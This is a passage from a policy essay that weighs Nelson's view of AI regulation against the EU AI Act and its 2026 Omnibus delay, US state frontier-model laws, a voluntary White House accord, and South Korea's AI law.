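Nelson's argument applies best to detailed technical rules, which may soon be out of date because AI changes quickly. The Brookings essay makes the same point, noting that lawmakers tend to imagine the future in terms of what they already know. Members of Congress have introduced more than 300 bills on AI, and state legislators about 1,200, so they have many chances to get the details wrong. But this speed also makes waiting riskier. Governments had decades to study the effects of the internet and still responded late to some of them. With AI, they may have only a few years before companies and public services depend on it.

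The comparison is weaker on competition. The early internet let a small company reach the world over networks it didn't own, but few firms can afford to build the most advanced AI. The Brookings essay warns that companies controlling chips, cloud computing or models could shut out rivals who build applications on them. It also reports that open models are pushing prices down, so control over models may not last. If it does, leaving the market alone would not recreate the conditions Nelson remembers.

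The Korean case suggests caution, because the government's rule strengthened the carriers that already controlled access to customers. But regulators can also rule against a dominant carrier. In December 2024, Switzerland's communications commission found that Swisscom had abused its dominant position and ordered it to exchange traffic with a small rival, Init7, for free. Even this decision in favor of competition came eleven years after Init7 complained in 2013, and Swisscom could still appeal.

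The comparison fails most clearly for irreversible harms. If Korea repealed its fees, prices could fall and companies could install new caches, though Twitch might not return. If a developer publishes a model that helps amateurs attack hospitals, others will copy it, and no later law can recall every copy. Nelson's approach of waiting to see which problems appear works when the first cases are small enough to learn from. His examples from the internet mostly fit that description.

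This doesn't justify every early rule, since a ban based on a mistaken fear could prevent useful inventions without anyone ever knowing. A duty to test a model for specific dangerous abilities before publishing it is easier to reverse. If the fear proves wrong, a legislature can repeal the duty, and developers will have lost some time and money.

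## How does he judge the American and European approaches, and what has happened since?

Nelson opens his chapter in Feigenbaum and Nelson by complaining that Brussels and Washington "are drafting laws to fix AI" while failing to address "far more fundamental policy issues". When the volume appeared in February 2024, EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act but had not yet formally adopted it. His complaint is about priorities, and he names no provision he would change. He writes that South Korea and India are taking a more comprehensive approach that could, "if done right", leave them better placed to benefit from emerging technologies, "whatever they may be".

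### Why the basics might come first

That last phrase suggests the strongest reason for his priorities. Lawmakers can't know which technology will matter most in ten years, but nearly all the candidates will need good networks, secure systems and usable data. Nelson leaves most of this reasoning implicit. Of the issues on his list, he connects AI only to data, privacy and copyright, so its links to connectivity, security and identity are an inference, though an easy one.

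Suppose a rural hospital wants to use an AI tool that looks for tumors in scans. It needs a fast connection to send the scans, and permission to send them abroad if the tool runs in a foreign data center. Its records must be in a form the tool can read, and privacy law must allow the tool to use them. The hospital must also verify doctors' identities before they see the results, and keep hackers out. An AI law that makes the vendor test the tool's accuracy solves none of these problems.

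Conversely, the hospital could have excellent broadband and sound privacy rules and still buy a tool that misses tumors in younger women because the training data included too few of their scans. Nelson gives governments a good reason to work on the basics, but he doesn't show that they should do so instead of writing AI laws, because he offers no evidence that one job takes time away from the other.

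### The eleven issues and America's grades

Nelson grades the United States on his eleven issues, using A for superior, B for above average, C for average, F for failing and I for incomplete.

| Issue | US grade | Nelson's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the unconnected | A | Biden won bipartisan support for a 2021 law with roughly $65 billion for internet access |
| Broadband competition | B | Consumers have more choices than ten years ago, partly because the White House pressed the military to give up radio spectrum |
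| Encryption | C | Officials have contradicted each other under both parties |
| Cybersecurity of government systems | B | Three administrations followed consistent policies, but each suffered a major breach |
| Cybersecurity of nongovernment systems | A | Companies spend more on defense and share information about threats |
| Digital identity | C | Federal efforts have started and stopped, and many Americans resist a national identity card |
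| Content moderation | C | Politicians demand both free speech and the removal of posts they dislike |
| Data localization | A, falling fast | Washington long defended cross-border data flows, then dropped that position at the World Trade Organization in October 2023 |
| Data architecture | B | Agencies and industries handle data separately, without a shared vision |
| Data protection | I | Congress has passed no comprehensive law |
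| Online copyright | C | Courts are making policy piecemeal because legislators have not |

AI regulation isn't among the eleven. Byoung-il Oh added it himself and gave South Korea a C. Elina Noor likewise added digital inclusion when she graded Malaysia.

Six of the eleven American grades are B or better, so they don't show a government that neglects fundamentals. Nelson's complaint fits Washington best on data protection and copyright, two of the issues he himself connects to AI. Even there, he doesn't blame a preoccupation with AI laws. The Obama administration proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, and many people expected Biden to build on it. Nelson attributes the failure to do so to partisan politics, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and a lack of clear ideas about AI and privacy. In his account, AI has made privacy law harder to write.

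Nelson says the grades indicate where the White House has put time and attention into finding consensus, but they also reflect other things. He gives an A for the security of private systems, though he credits mostly companies and says the area has less need of White House leadership. He credits the A for connecting the unconnected mainly to Biden, because earlier presidents could not get bipartisan support for bold new programs.

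According to the volume, readers shouldn't use the grades to compare countries, because each author applied their own standard and Nelson was an easier grader than some of the others, Oh in particular. Korea's F and America's B for the security of government systems therefore don't show that the US government protects its systems better. The report cards also can't support Nelson's suggestion that Korea's broader approach is more promising.

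Nobody in the volume graded the European Union. Apart from the opening complaint, Nelson mainly criticizes Brussels there for its interest in "sender pays" network fees. The charge of neglect is weak in Europe's case, because by 2024 the EU already had a general data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which Nelson mentions and which covers harmful content online. Later that year it adopted cybersecurity rules for digital products. One can still argue that these laws are badly designed.

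### What the EU AI Act regulates

Nelson doesn't discuss the final AI Act, or the American and Korean laws that followed, in his Carnegie writing. Readers can still use these laws to test his claim about priorities and to see how much of the Act a critic of model-level rules would oppose.

Most of the Act is uses-based. The table follows the European Commission's current overview of the law.

| Part of the Act | Kind of rule | Examples | Applies from |
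|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | Uses-based | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Model-level | Documenting the model, summarizing its training data | August 2025 |
| Disclosure duties | Mostly uses-based | Telling people they are talking to a chatbot, labeling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" | Uses-based, but it also requires safeguards from developers | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | December 2026 |
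| High-risk uses | Uses-based | Sorting job applications, scoring loan applicants | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Uses-based | Safety components in lifts and toys | August 2028 |

A system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a video game or spam filter built with similar technology usually faces no special rules. Before selling a high-risk system, developers must assess its risks, use good data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Employers and banks that use such systems must monitor the systems and tell people when AI helps make a decision about them.

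The part of the law that covers models themselves is smaller, but it applies however customers use them. According to the European Commission's FAQ, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it, which partly answers the objection that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do.

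So a critic who accepts rules on uses but opposes rules on models would object to only one of the six parts in the table. A critic of heavy rules would object more to the high-risk duties. Nelson made neither objection in 2024. The Act also doesn't fit his contrast between AI laws and fundamentals very well, because it contains rules on data quality, cybersecurity and copyright. The copyright rules may even conflict with his position, since he wanted fewer barriers to training on copyrighted works and the Act makes developers respect the wishes of owners who have opted out.

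The Act's method is also closer to Nelson's idea of standardization than his opening line might suggest. It sets goals and leaves much of the technical detail to standards that industry helps write. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but regulators will presume that those that do are complying with the law. That could still push most companies toward a single approach, which is the outcome he worries about.

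### The delay and the new ban

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, but they missed their August 2025 deadline. Many national authorities were not ready either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), therefore moved the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

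People who warn against early rules can fairly cite this episode. Lawmakers set a date for detailed duties before anyone had written the standards explaining how to meet them, and the Omnibus says compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. But the high-risk duties have never applied, so Europe has no evidence yet of whether they help or hurt. The delay is also poor evidence for Nelson's point about priorities, because standards bodies and national authorities caused it, not overloaded lawmakers. The National Law Review says companies would be wrong to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause in AI regulation. The EU kept the duties, gave the Commission's AI Office more power, and added a ban.

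The new ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks it by selling a tool meant for this purpose. A developer of an ordinary image generator can also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. Possible safeguards include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. Developers may still build models that are able to make such images. The ban regulates a use of AI but also affects how developers train and release their models, so the line between regulating uses and regulating models is less clear in practice than in theory.

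The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. It was too early to judge the law after one day, but the report shows that enforcers still have a lot of work to do.

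The Omnibus also changes the rules on data, Nelson's own subject. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool ranks one ethnic group lower needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and EU privacy law normally restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organizations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including anonymized or artificial data, won't work. They can't pass it on, and they have to delete it once they have corrected the bias. A government that took Nelson's advice and began with data protection would soon have had to decide whether to allow sensitive data to be used to correct bias in AI.

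### Washington and the states

Congress has still passed no general AI law, so of the two governments Nelson complained about, only the European Union has enacted the kind of law he described. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong AI legislation became much more likely after the November 2026 midterm elections, though it would need President Trump's signature.

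Several states have since acted. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, published in November 2026, describes the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from July 2026, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

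All three laws put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, and none on the bank or employer that uses a model. Someone who thinks governments should regulate uses rather than models has more reason to object to these state laws than to most of the EU AI Act. The laws do let developers write their own safety frameworks, which gives them some of the flexibility that Nelson values in cybersecurity policy. He reported a similar shift to the states in data protection, with most of the activity in state capitals and cities because Congress had not acted.

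On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Its main elements are internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It covers frontier systems and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end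 of the month.

A president who personally brings companies together is using one of the tools Nelson recommends. The accord still falls short of what Nelson calls digital leadership, because it deals with safety at a few companies and does not close the gaps he found in federal policy on privacy, copyright and digital identity.

### South Korea's own AI law

South Korea complicates Nelson's contrast most, because it was already drafting an AI law when he praised its broader approach. Oh's chapter in the same volume describes a bill that passed committee review in the National Assembly in February 2023, a year before the volume appeared. The bill's principle was "allow first, regulate later". Oh reports that civil society groups objected because it banned no uses of AI and had no penalties for breaking its rules on high-risk systems. His C reflects too little regulation of AI.

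Oh's examples support Nelson on one point, because they include a case where a regulator could act without an AI law. In 2021 Korea's privacy regulator fined the developer of a chatbot called Lee Luda about $78,000 for misusing personal information. The same year, it emerged that the justice ministry had given private companies about 170 million records, including facial recognition data, to train and check AI without people's consent. Both were data protection problems. But the fine did not address complaints that Lee Luda produced hate speech. Privacy law alone also would not have made public institutions review their AI recruitment tools, which Oh says some used without first checking how well they worked. Those institutions also lacked the data to answer people who complained.

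Korea has since passed a general AI law, which was due to take effect in January 2026. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticized the law's broad definitions, rigid research mandates and blunt triggers for regulation, and urged the National Assembly to fix them before then. ITIF was particularly worried that putting so much AI policy into a single law would lock in the bad parts along with the good.
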